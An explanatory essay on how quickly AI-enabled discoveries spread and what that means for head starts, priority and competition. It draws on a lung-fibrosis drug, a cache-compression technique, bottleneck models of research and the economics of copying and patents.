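# How Fast AI-Enabled Discoveries Spread, and What That Does to Priority and Competition

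## The steps from discovery to wide use

Diffusion is the spread of a result or technology from those who first have it to others who use it. Economists study it because an invention raises incomes or lengthens lives only when many people use it. Historians and sociologists of science study it because a finding becomes part of a field's shared knowledge only after others have read it, checked it and built on it. Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce results, and their readers and rivals use it to understand and reproduce them. If discoveries spread much sooner as a result, a discoverer may have less time to profit from one or to take the credit, but the public won't necessarily benefit any earlier.

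A discovery that reaches the public usually passes through six steps: the discovery itself, disclosure, copying or independent rediscovery by others, testing and approval, first sale, and wide use. The order varies. Software often reaches users before anyone has tested it well, and a firm that relies on secrecy may sell a product first and disclose only what buyers can work out from it. A new drug goes through all six steps because it needs a factory and a regulator's approval, neither of which a mathematical proof requires.

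### A drug: rentosertib

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and has a median survival of two to four years after diagnosis. It was developed by Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company built around AI. In 2019 the company's software combined patients' tissue data with text from papers, grant applications and trial records to rank proteins that a drug might act on. TNIK, an enzyme that researchers had not studied as a target for treating this disease, came first on one list. A second program then generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the promising ones. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, the molecule that a company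 picks to take towards human trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) says such early work usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, so by the company's own comparison AI saved roughly 1 to 2.5 years.

Ren and colleagues cite an international patent application for the molecule with a 2022 publication number. A competitor who watched patents could therefore have known of the molecule more than a year before the journal paper appeared in March 2024.

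Alex Zhavoronkov, chief executive of Insilico Medicine, told reporters that AI speeds up the work until a drug candidate is chosen, but that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". According to the company's own account, *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, it chose its candidate in February 2021, began human tests that year, and ran a trial in 71 patients from April 2023 to August 2024. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was short and divided its 71 patients among four groups. In July 2026 the company announced a larger trial to determine whether the drug works, with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company plans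 to enrol the last patient in November 2028, have first results in December 2029, and receive approval in September 2030.

The time from candidate to planned approval is nine years and seven months. Even if the software had delivered a finished molecule overnight in 2019, the same trials would have put approval in early 2029.

### A software technique: TurboQuant

A language model stores numerical data about the text it has already processed in a key-value cache. For long documents, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. InfoQ's *Google's TurboQuant Compression May Support Faster Inference* (2026) cites an estimate of 328 gigabytes of cache for a 140-gigabyte model. TurboQuant compresses the cache without retraining the model. It rotates the data so that a few values don't dwarf the rest, rounds each value to one of a small fixed set, and uses one more bit to correct the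 rounding error. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) announced the method in *TurboQuant*, a Google Research blog post of 24 March, and reported a cache at least six times smaller with no loss of accuracy.

Google released no code with the announcement, but outside developers had a first working version within 48 hours and five independent ones within two weeks, according to the developer Alan West in *Google Dropped TurboQuant Two Weeks Ago. The Community Already Made It Usable*. West notes that a bug had inflated the first version's results. One plugin, *turboquant-vllm*, went from paper to working software in 72 hours, according to its developer. According to PyPI's *turboquant-plus-vllm*, the method became part of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on 15 April, 22 days after Google's post.

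General use came more slowly. vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* reports that accuracy dropped in some settings, and the project kept an older 8-bit format as the default. Engineers at the chip maker AMD had to rewrite much of the low-level code. *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one test the open-source version ran at 32% of the speed of an uncompressed cache, and the best rewritten version at 95%. The engineers also dropped the error-correcting bit from their recommended setting because it added work without improving accuracy. On servers handling many long conversations at once, the typical wait for a first word fell from 13.9 seconds to 0.89. Many users have no such workload. InfoQ cites an outside estimate of 30 to 40% for realistic savings, far below the advertised sixfold.

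### Three meanings of speed

People who say that a technology "diffuses fast" may mean that little time passes before rivals know of it, before rivals can match it, or before most of its potential users have it. Each of these intervals differs greatly between the two cases.

| Interval | Rentosertib | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|
| Until rivals know | About three years, from the target in 2019 to the patent application in 2022 | Almost a year, from the paper to general notice |
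| Until rivals can match it | Probably years, since a competing molecule needs its own trials | Two days after Google's announcement for a rough copy, three weeks for a version inside vLLM |
| Until most users have it | Some time after September 2030, if the trial succeeds | Not yet in mid-2026 |

Google promoted TurboQuant almost a year after the paper became public, when it was already "old", as Kaitchup's *TurboQuant* puts it. The copying lag, meaning the time from one party's innovation to a rival's working equivalent, is therefore two days if counted from Google's announcement and close to a year if counted from the paper. Most of the longer lag reflects inattention to the paper. Any claim about how quickly rivals copy depends on which starting date is used. AI tools that read every new paper could remove the delay caused by inattention, even if they didn't speed up programming.

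Software can also go from discovery to wide use quickly. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, began as a blog post. About a year later, a Hugging Face community article, *Muon vs MuonClip vs Muon+AdamW for Fine-Tuning* (2025), described it as mainstream. That is an enthusiast's judgement, but NVIDIA has built Muon into its training software and lists the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among those trained with it. Here too, the engineering took effort, because Muon needs the data for a whole layer of the model at once, while the usual software splits each layer across many chips. NVIDIA had to divide the work differently.

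The adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country or sector. If any country approves the drug rentosertib, the lag in the first country to do so will be about eleven years.

First-mover advantage is the profit or position a firm gains by entering a market first rather than by having a better product. If rentosertib reaches pharmacies before any other drug that blocks TNIK, it may win some of its sales simply because doctors are used to prescribing it. A fast follower is a firm that enters soon after the pioneer and learns from it. A company with a rival TNIK drug would know from Insilico's trials whether blocking TNIK works in patients, which is expensive to find out.

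Scientists compete for priority, which is recognition as the first to make a discovery public. A researcher can lose it when another team publishes the same result first, which is called scooping. Sometimes two or more parties find the same thing independently, which historians call multiple discovery. Researchers also dispute how later papers credit earlier work. In *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, Jianyang Gao alleges that Google's TurboQuant paper misdescribes RaBitQ, an earlier compression method of which Gao was the lead author. Gao says that Google's team received these objections by email before submitting the paper to a conference.

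### The S-shaped curve

Technologies rarely spread at a steady rate. The share of potential users who have a technology often grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-shaped curve when plotted against time.

A hypothetical example shows why adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories could use a new technique and that ten already do. Each year, every user shows the technique to one other laboratory, picked at random, which adopts it if it hasn't already. If A laboratories use the technique now, about A × (1 − A/1000) more will adopt it in the coming year. The number of users then grows from 10 to 20, 39, 77, 149, 275, 474, 724, 924 and 994 in successive years. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to spread the technique. It peaks in the seventh year, with about 250 new users, then falls because most of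 the laboratories that users approach already have the technique.

There are two ways to speed this up. If the first ten laboratories start sooner, the whole curve moves earlier but keeps its shape, so the climb from 10 to 994 still takes nine years. If each user passes the technique on every six months, the climb takes only four and a half years. A faster discovery only makes the first laboratories start sooner. Shortening the climb requires changing something for the users, such as the cost of trying the technique or the skill it demands.

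The curve also leaves out intensity of use, or how much adopters use a technology. A laboratory that tried the technique once counts the same as one that runs it daily. Adoption does not guarantee much benefit either. The economist Alexander Oettl (2026) recalls in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that factories gained little when they merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor, and that the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the buildings.

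### Where AI can act

AI can help at nearly every step, though unevenly. Oettl divides innovation into finding a question, an idea and a design and then testing it, and considers AI strongest at present in design, where a program can search more molecules or circuit layouts than people could ever examine. Copying a published method mostly means reading a paper and writing code, and researchers already give AI parts of both jobs. At the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco seminar where the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) presented *AI in Research & Development*, the host, Huiyu Li, described having AI check whether a paper was consistent with its code. AI can also help plan drug trials, and Insilico Medicine uses a program to predict and improve trial outcomes, but AI cannot shorten a 52-week treatment. Software avoids this wait because its tests run on computers, so an AI system can go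 from idea to test and back thousands of times. AI helps least directly with wide use, which depends on training people and reorganising their work.

Oettl cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million natural-science papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. Some of that gap may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools first. The analysis also found that the range of topics under study had shrunk by 4.6%. If more researchers work on the same problems with the same tools, multiple discovery should become more common, although the analysis did not measure that.

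### Three expectations

Forecasts of how AI will affect head starts fall into three broad groups. Some forecasters, including Jones and Oettl, expect institutions and physical work to keep wide use slow, however quickly AI produces results. Others expect rivals with similar tools to copy or rediscover each result so soon that a head start loses most of its value. Still others think faster progress could make even a short head start decisive.

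A lead can be measured in time, as how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current position, or in progress, as how much more the leader knows or can do at a given moment. A laboratory that is six months ahead and makes one advance a month is six advances ahead. If both sides speed up to ten advances a month, a six-month lead equals sixty advances.

The two sides disagree partly because they are measuring different intervals. Those who expect slow change mostly mean the time until most users have a technology, while those who expect head starts to erode mostly mean the copying lag. Both can be right, as they are about TurboQuant. But they also disagree about whether AI will speed up trials, construction and regulation, or only work done at a computer, and about how much a follower can learn from what the leader publishes and sells. Google's paper was enough to rebuild TurboQuant,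 but a firm can also publish nothing. The hardest question to settle is whether having a lead helps a firm move even faster. If it does, a follower could copy every product within weeks and still fall further behind, as long as the leader keeps its best research tools to itself.

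## The case that institutions and physical work will set the pace

Even someone who thinks AI is capable can expect its discoveries to reach wide use slowly. The best-known statement of this view is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet. In their newsletter, which they renamed after the essay, they write that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

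Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages: the method, products built on it, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and governments. A different problem slows each stage. Researchers concentrate on the same few ideas. Products work in a demonstration long before they work reliably, though a better model may help with that. People need time to learn a new tool. Organisations need longer to change their jobs, contracts and rules, and a better model can't change, for example, a hospital's liability rules.

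Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes an example from Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital with that experience has good reason to test the next tool for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people, which limits how fast anyone can learn about medicine or economic policy.

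On this view, AI may keep speeding up the wrong steps because earlier software already captured many of the easy savings in office work, and most of the remaining delays are ones that software could not remove. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows what the delay costs.

They also object to treating access as use. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old and are a poor guide to how much people use AI today.

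### Ideas that don't turn into growth

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, reaches a similar conclusion from data on firms. In standard theory, economic growth depends on the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. One explanation is that ideas have become harder to find. The economist Nick Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If that is the whole problem, adding millions of AI researchers would be the right remedy.

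Teresa Fort and colleagues disagree. They examined more than four decades of data on American businesses and found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that each idea helps a firm grow about as much as it used to. The growth common to all firms, whatever their ideas, has declined. EIG suspects this is because ideas now spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest, but it also considers slower labour force growth and incumbents' use of political connections to hold off competitors as possible causes. Fort's team did not test these causes, so slow spread remains a plausible guess. If EIG is right about it, the same evidence counts against expecting rivals to catch up quickly, because the leading firms have been pulling away.

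### Acemoglu's forecast and Amodei's

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies three figures: the share of American work that AI could affect (20%), the share of that work where firms could profitably use it (23%), and the cost savings there (14.4%). He then lowers the estimate to 0.53% by assuming that AI will save only a quarter as much in tasks that are hard to learn.

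The estimate leaves out gains from AI-driven scientific discoveries. Acemoglu accepts that AI might have "revolutionary effects by changing the process of science", but judges that large advances of this kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". The estimate therefore cannot show that such discoveries will spread slowly. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected to the 10-year cut-off. Cowen wrote that if many of the gains come in years 10 to 15, the paper is misleading even if its wording is defensible.

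Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a very different forecast the same year. He expects biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years once AI is powerful enough. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) compare the two forecasts and warn that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, partly because optimism helps them raise money.

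Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Amodei's list of the main obstacles in biology: "data, the speed of the physical world, and intrinsic complexity". Amodei also concedes that clinical trial rules, habits and governments will slow progress. According to a footnote quoted in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, even AI that builds better AI will have less effect than people imagine, because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence".

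Amodei and the Princeton authors name many of the same bottlenecks but disagree about how far AI can shorten them. Bottlenecks are slow steps that limit the whole process however fast the others become. In an interview, Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that the biggest barriers to progress today "are rarely a lack of intelligence".

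### Electricity in factories

The historical model for slow change comes from the economist Paul David. In 1987 fellow economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered in a 1990 paper that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to the paper, electricity barely showed in the national figures two decades after Thomas Edison opened the first power stations.

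Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* describes factories of the time, where a huge steam engine turned overhead shafts. Belts and pulleys carried the power down to machines packed closely together. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor kept the shafts and belts, so the machines stayed in a layout that suited the shafts better than the work.

Large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own small motor. It saved energy and let firms put up lighter, single-storey buildings, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. These advantages were clear in principle well before the 1920s, when factories started adopting it. David argues that the delay occurred because people had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and architects and engineers learned the new approach only by doing this. DeLong,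 in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, puts the wait at nearly half a century from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s.

This evidence is about wide use and has little to do with copying, because the motor was never secret and any factory owner could buy one. The delay also varies between technologies. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) observes that computers raised productivity faster than steam had.

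### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalized from the electricity story to explain why productivity statistics are disappointing at first. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 100 machines a year, and the owner moves ten of them to redesigning the plant. Output falls to 90, and official statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity because they count the ten workers' wages as a cost but don't count the new layout as a product. Once the layout is ready, the same 100 workers make 120 machines. Measured productivity jumps by a third, although the new factory is only 20% better than the old one. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

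*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, tries to explain why productivity growth had fallen by half or more just as AI was improving quickly. The J-curve, in which firms spend on AI before the gains appear, explains such a gap well but is a poor guide to what comes next. For some years, spending that will eventually pay off and spending that is wasted look the same in the statistics.

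### The bottleneck formula

A little arithmetic shows how much the slow steps matter. Suppose that a project takes time T, and that AI makes a share s of it m times faster. The untouched part still takes (1 − s)T, and the rest now takes sT/m. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, four for research and eight for trials, approval and building a factory. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the research takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 8.4. Even if the research took no time, the process would still take eight years, making it only 1.5 times faster. Halving the time for trials, approval and construction would also save four years, without any AI.

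Amodei forecasts a speed-up of about ten times. If AI shortened each project by that much, the steps it didn't speed up could take no more than a tenth of the present time, or 1.2 years out of the 12. Drugs could be developed that quickly only if something like the remark about one-year trials were true.

The formula gives the time one project takes, but a field can also advance by running more projects at once. If AI supplied ten times as many good drug candidates, and hospitals had the patients and staff to test them all, ten times as many drugs would eventually reach the market each year, though the first of them would still be eight years away.

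The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which thinking work makes up about a third of the economy. If machines did all of it at no cost, output would rise by only 50%, the same factor of 1.5 as in the drug example. In a fuller model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI raises output just 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40.

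### Benjamin Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a more flexible version for research itself, so it covers discovery and any testing that counts as research, but not sale or wide use. Jones treats research as a large set of tasks and asks what share of them AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest.

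The third depends on how the outputs of the tasks combine. If r is the output of a task, progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI makes one of them a million times more productive. With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and progress rises about 500,000-fold. As θ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and progress rises 1,000-fold. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and progress doesn't quite double.

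Jones mostly uses θ = −1. Machines and other non-labour costs take about a third of research spending. If they all became infinitely productive, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory would also no longer need to spend that third of its budget on machines, and could use it to hire more people. This would multiply output by another 1.5, for a total speed-up of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Jones's other cases follow from similar reasoning.

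| What AI can do | Rate of progress, at most |
|---|---|
| Infinite productivity in half the tasks that machines do now | 1.44 times today's |
| Infinite productivity in all the tasks that machines do now | 2.25 times |
| The same, and AI takes over 25% of human research tasks | 4 times |
| The same, and AI takes over 90% of human research tasks | 225 times |

How much AI speeds up research depends far more on the range of tasks it can do than on how well it does a few of them. For a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over about half of what human researchers now do, however intelligent it is. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter": if more than half of the tasks humans now do can't be done on a computer, the geniuses won't produce a tenfold speed-up.

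*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. It judges that six of them, such as writing grant applications, need only abstract reasoning. The others include preparing tissue samples and running instruments. If AI took over only those six reasoning tasks, Jones's formula would cap the speed-up at about seven. This figure is rough because the tasks don't take equal time.

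The cap is also very sensitive to θ. With θ = −0.5 instead of −1, the same six tasks would allow a speed-up of about 18, well above Amodei's forecast. Jones has some evidence for −1. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a typical value close to −1, but they compared teams of people rather than changing what machines could do. Jones also argues that a computer does in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This seems right for a tool that does one task, as a regression program does, but AI may come to do many.

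The model predicts that the pace of progress will vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, Jones expects that very capable AI could multiply progress enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments, so they would speed up less. The slower fields then create a second bottleneck by holding back the economy as a whole.

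### Can AI shorten the slow steps?

The best reply is that the slow steps are not fixed. The bottleneck formula and Jones's model both calculate how much AI can achieve if it does not speed up certain steps, but whether it will speed them up is in dispute. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* wondered how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei lists, given far more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into a single topic.

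Better design can shorten a test. Other things being equal, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works, which can save time because recruiting patients often takes longer than treating them. Researchers can also get more from each test. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares software engineers, who try things constantly because each attempt takes little effort, with the builders of space probes, who get only a few chances and so work hard to get the probe right and fit in as many experiments as they can. A very capable AI would do the same with slow experiments.

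The comparison is imperfect because engineers know the physics needed to calculate a probe's path, but nobody can yet calculate what a new molecule will do in a human body. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Martin Borch Jensen of Gordian Biotechnology says that AI will get stuck on questions that need data researchers can't produce at scale, such as data from living animals.

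Delays caused by institutions are different because people can decide to remove them. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists many, including 12 to 18 months to get a grant and months more for ethics approval or a contract between two universities. Blekhman also describes Capable, a startup that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system is AI. Much of the time saved came from an on-site animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman reasonably takes this as proof that AI was not the bottleneck. But it is also an example of AI giving a new firm a reason to remove delays that older laboratories put up with. The example does not show whether trials in people could be sped up in the same way.

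Second Thoughts suggests that startups, or countries with little regulation, might adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. A new firm in 1900 would have had a similar advantage in adopting electricity because, unlike existing owners, it had no working factory full of shafts to keep. AI might also adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required firms to reorganise the job around them. These arguments are most convincing for work such as accounting or software, where a newcomer needs little equipment and few permits. They are weaker for drug development, where a new company faces the same regulator as an old one.

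Epoch AI accepts that research involves a great deal of hands-on work but doesn't expect slow change overall. It thinks AI will spread through ordinary jobs first, which could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times faster than it does today. Research would then speed up too, helped by the equipment and infrastructure that a larger economy could build.

### What would count against the view

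Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better ones with little human help, and that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about their whole argument. Even so, self-improvement would be only indirect evidence against them, because they expect the obstacles outside AI laboratories to remain whatever happens inside.

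Much faster late steps would be much stronger evidence against this view. The argument from physical work would be seriously weakened if new drugs for many diseases regularly went from candidate to approval in three years under ordinary safety standards. The argument from institutions would be weakened if established hospitals and manufacturers rebuilt their work around AI within a few years, or if newcomers replaced them that fast. In both cases, the relevant measure is how intensively AI is used. An AI-written proof of a famous theorem would not count against the view, because a proof doesn't require a trial.

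## The case that faster copying will erode head starts

How long a discoverer has a discovery alone depends on how soon others copy it or find it independently. AI could make both happen sooner, even if most of the public waits as long as ever for the finished product. Slow trials and slow adoption by customers don't determine the length of the head start, because they hold back everyone who has the discovery.

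### Why following costs less than leading

A discoverer pays for failed attempts as well as the one that works, but a follower who learns which one worked can skip many of the failures. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three AI companies divided their spending on research computing. They put OpenAI's total at about $5 billion in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, training data and unreleased models. A rival who knew exactly what to build could in principle have repeated the final runs for about a tenth of the total.

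Real followers seem to save much less. Final training runs took 22.6% of the research computing budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that were behind OpenAI and had a strong incentive to learn from it. Those shares should have been far higher if the companies could have copied every useful finding. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and relies on rough estimates.

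Just knowing that something works also helps others copy it, because they know the effort is worth making. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

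Knowing where to look can save even more. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found security flaws in software, the security firm AISLE showed small, cheap models only the relevant pieces of code. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, these models recovered much of the same analysis. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the cheap models needed very detailed context, including a description of the flaw. That is a good reason to doubt that they could have found the flaws themselves, but a follower often has this kind of help because the discoverer has published it.

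### What AI adds

Followers had these advantages long before AI, but AI now reduces the work of reading, reverse-engineering and rebuilding what someone else has made. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard used an AI coding agent to rewrite chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, in about five working days. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites an analysis that found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The old licence required anyone who distributed a modified version to share it on the same terms, and Blanchard released the new code under a licence without that condition.

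Hatta argues that the cost of rewriting software is falling even faster than the cost of writing it from scratch, because rewriting is easier for current models. The argument about head starts depends heavily on this claim, because if AI made creating and copying cheaper in the same proportion, followers would have no greater cost advantage than before. The claim is plausible, but Hatta doesn't measure it and expects the largest systems to remain hard to rebuild.

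Also in March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-written reimplementations appeared within 48 hours. Anthropic's takedown notices reached direct copies but not the rewrites, and no court has yet ruled on whether such a rewrite counts as independent work. Copying was unusually easy in both cases, because Blanchard had maintained chardet for more than a decade and the people who rewrote Claude Code had its source. A rival who sees only the finished product has more to work out.

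Rivals can also rent the model that made a discovery. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture and timed the announcement to the model's full public release. Anyone could then use the same model to extend the proof or work on the next problem. Scientific American also describes two teams that used one OpenAI model on the same problem. Ragavan checked and redirected it every two hours, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built to propose and criticise solutions. Neither secrecy nor copyright protects a discoverer from rivals who reach the same result this way, because they haven't copied anything.

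Jay Barney, David Wingate and Barclay Burns argue in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* that a tool every firm uses can't give any one of them a lasting edge. They expect firms to compete on their employees' creativity instead, but a creative idea earns less if a competitor can rebuild it in a week.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose that a product earns a profit of P a year while its maker has no competitor, and nothing afterwards. Later profits are worth less than immediate ones. At a discount rate r of 10%, a dollar received a year from now is worth about 90 cents today. Adding up the discounted profits over a lead of L years gives

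value of the lead = P(1 − e^(−rL)) / r

where e is about 2.718. If P is $10 million and r is 10%, a lead of 3.4 years is worth about $28.8 million and a lead of four months about $3.3 million. A lead that never ended would be worth $100 million.

These figures are also the most a firm could spend on research without losing money. A project that just broke even with the longer lead would have to become 89% cheaper to break even with the shorter one. A project that cost $10 million would have to become about two thirds cheaper, while one that cost $3 million would still be profitable without any savings.

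AI might cut the cost of some software projects by 89%. It could not cut a project's cost by that much if laboratory work, trials and construction made up more than about 11% of the original cost, unless those became cheaper too. However, products that require such work are usually slower to copy, because a rival must do physical work as well. Head starts are most at risk for products that are expensive to discover but cheap to copy.

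The formula overstates the value of short leads because it assumes that the full profit arrives from the first day. Most products start with few customers, so the first four months would usually earn less than a third of a good year's profit. But the formula also assumes that the profit disappears when the lead ends, which is too pessimistic. The next table shows what happens if the innovator keeps part of the profit indefinitely.

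| Share of profit kept after the lead ends | Value with a 3.4-year lead | Value with a four-month lead | Loss from the shorter lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $28.8 million | $3.3 million | 89% |
| 10% | $35.9 million | $13.0 million | 64% |
| 50% | $64.4 million | $51.6 million | 20% |

Faster copying could ruin a firm that loses all its profit once rivals arrive, but it poses little threat to one that keeps half.

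### Will firms still invest?

The standard case for patents assumes that copying leaves innovators little profit. Scherer (2015) explains that when imitators enter quickly, an innovator's discounted profits can fall below the cost of the research. A firm that foresees this won't do the research. On this view, AI that speeds up copying will reduce investment unless it makes discovery correspondingly cheaper or the law keeps imitators out.

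The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine think that being first can pay well enough without patents or copyright. Boldrin and Levine (2005), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, write the return on an innovation as

R = pk/C

where p is the price of a copy, k is the number of copies and C is the cost of creating the innovation. It is worth creating if R is at least 1. Faster copying raises k and lowers p, but revenue is the two multiplied together. If the number of copies doubles and the price falls by 30%, revenue rises by 40%. If the price falls by 60%, revenue drops by 20%. The outcome depends on how many more people buy when the price falls.

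In Boldrin and Levine's model, the innovator earns revenue by selling the first copy, and buyers will pay more for it if they can make and sell copies of their own. The same technology may also reduce the cost of creating the work. They cite estimates that the cost of a sound studio fell from $50,000 to $1,000 between 1992 and 2002, while piracy cut music revenue by less than 20%.

AI-assisted copying fits this model badly in two ways. A rival who rebuilds a product from its documentation needs to buy at most one copy, at the ordinary price, so the innovator gets no share of the rival's sales. Boldrin and Levine also accept that the income from having the only copy shrinks towards nothing as copying gets faster.

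One of Boldrin and Levine's examples shows how an innovator can earn money despite being copied. The official report on the September 11 attacks had no copyright, and the publisher W. W. Norton had only the right to print it first. Although a rival edition appeared about two weeks later and readers downloaded millions of free copies, Boldrin and Levine estimate that Norton made at least about $1 million. But the government had already paid for the research and writing, so sales during Norton's two-week lead had to cover only the cost of a rush print run.

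Red Hat, a software company, had a more lasting source of income. In 2002 it charged $59.95 for its version of the free operating system Linux, and sold far more copies than others who legally sold the same software for $16. It later gave a version away and charged business customers for support. Buyers trusted the original engineers more than the copiers to provide that support.

AI may weaken this source of income too, because users can ask a chatbot for help instead. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% and revenue by nearly 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. These losses did not depend on a rival copying it. In the paper's model, AI makes software cheaper to create, but creators' income falls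 faster than their costs, so developers release fewer open-source packages and the average quality drops. The result reverses if only professional developers use AI, because they gain from cheaper programming while ordinary users still go to the creators for help.

Boldrin and Levine have better evidence from drugs. India stopped recognising patents on medicines in 1972, yet generic versions still took about five years to arrive after a drug's launch elsewhere. Generic manufacturers waited about a year to see whether a drug sold, then spent three or four years on copying it and getting regulatory approval. Boldrin and Levine assume that the original maker keeps half the market once generics arrive, and calculate that cutting its lead from ten years to five would cost it about 25% of the drug's value. They seem to have made an arithmetic error. With their own assumptions and a discount rate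 of 6%, the loss is only about 13%, which strengthens their case. If the original maker kept only a tenth of its profit, the loss would be 34%.

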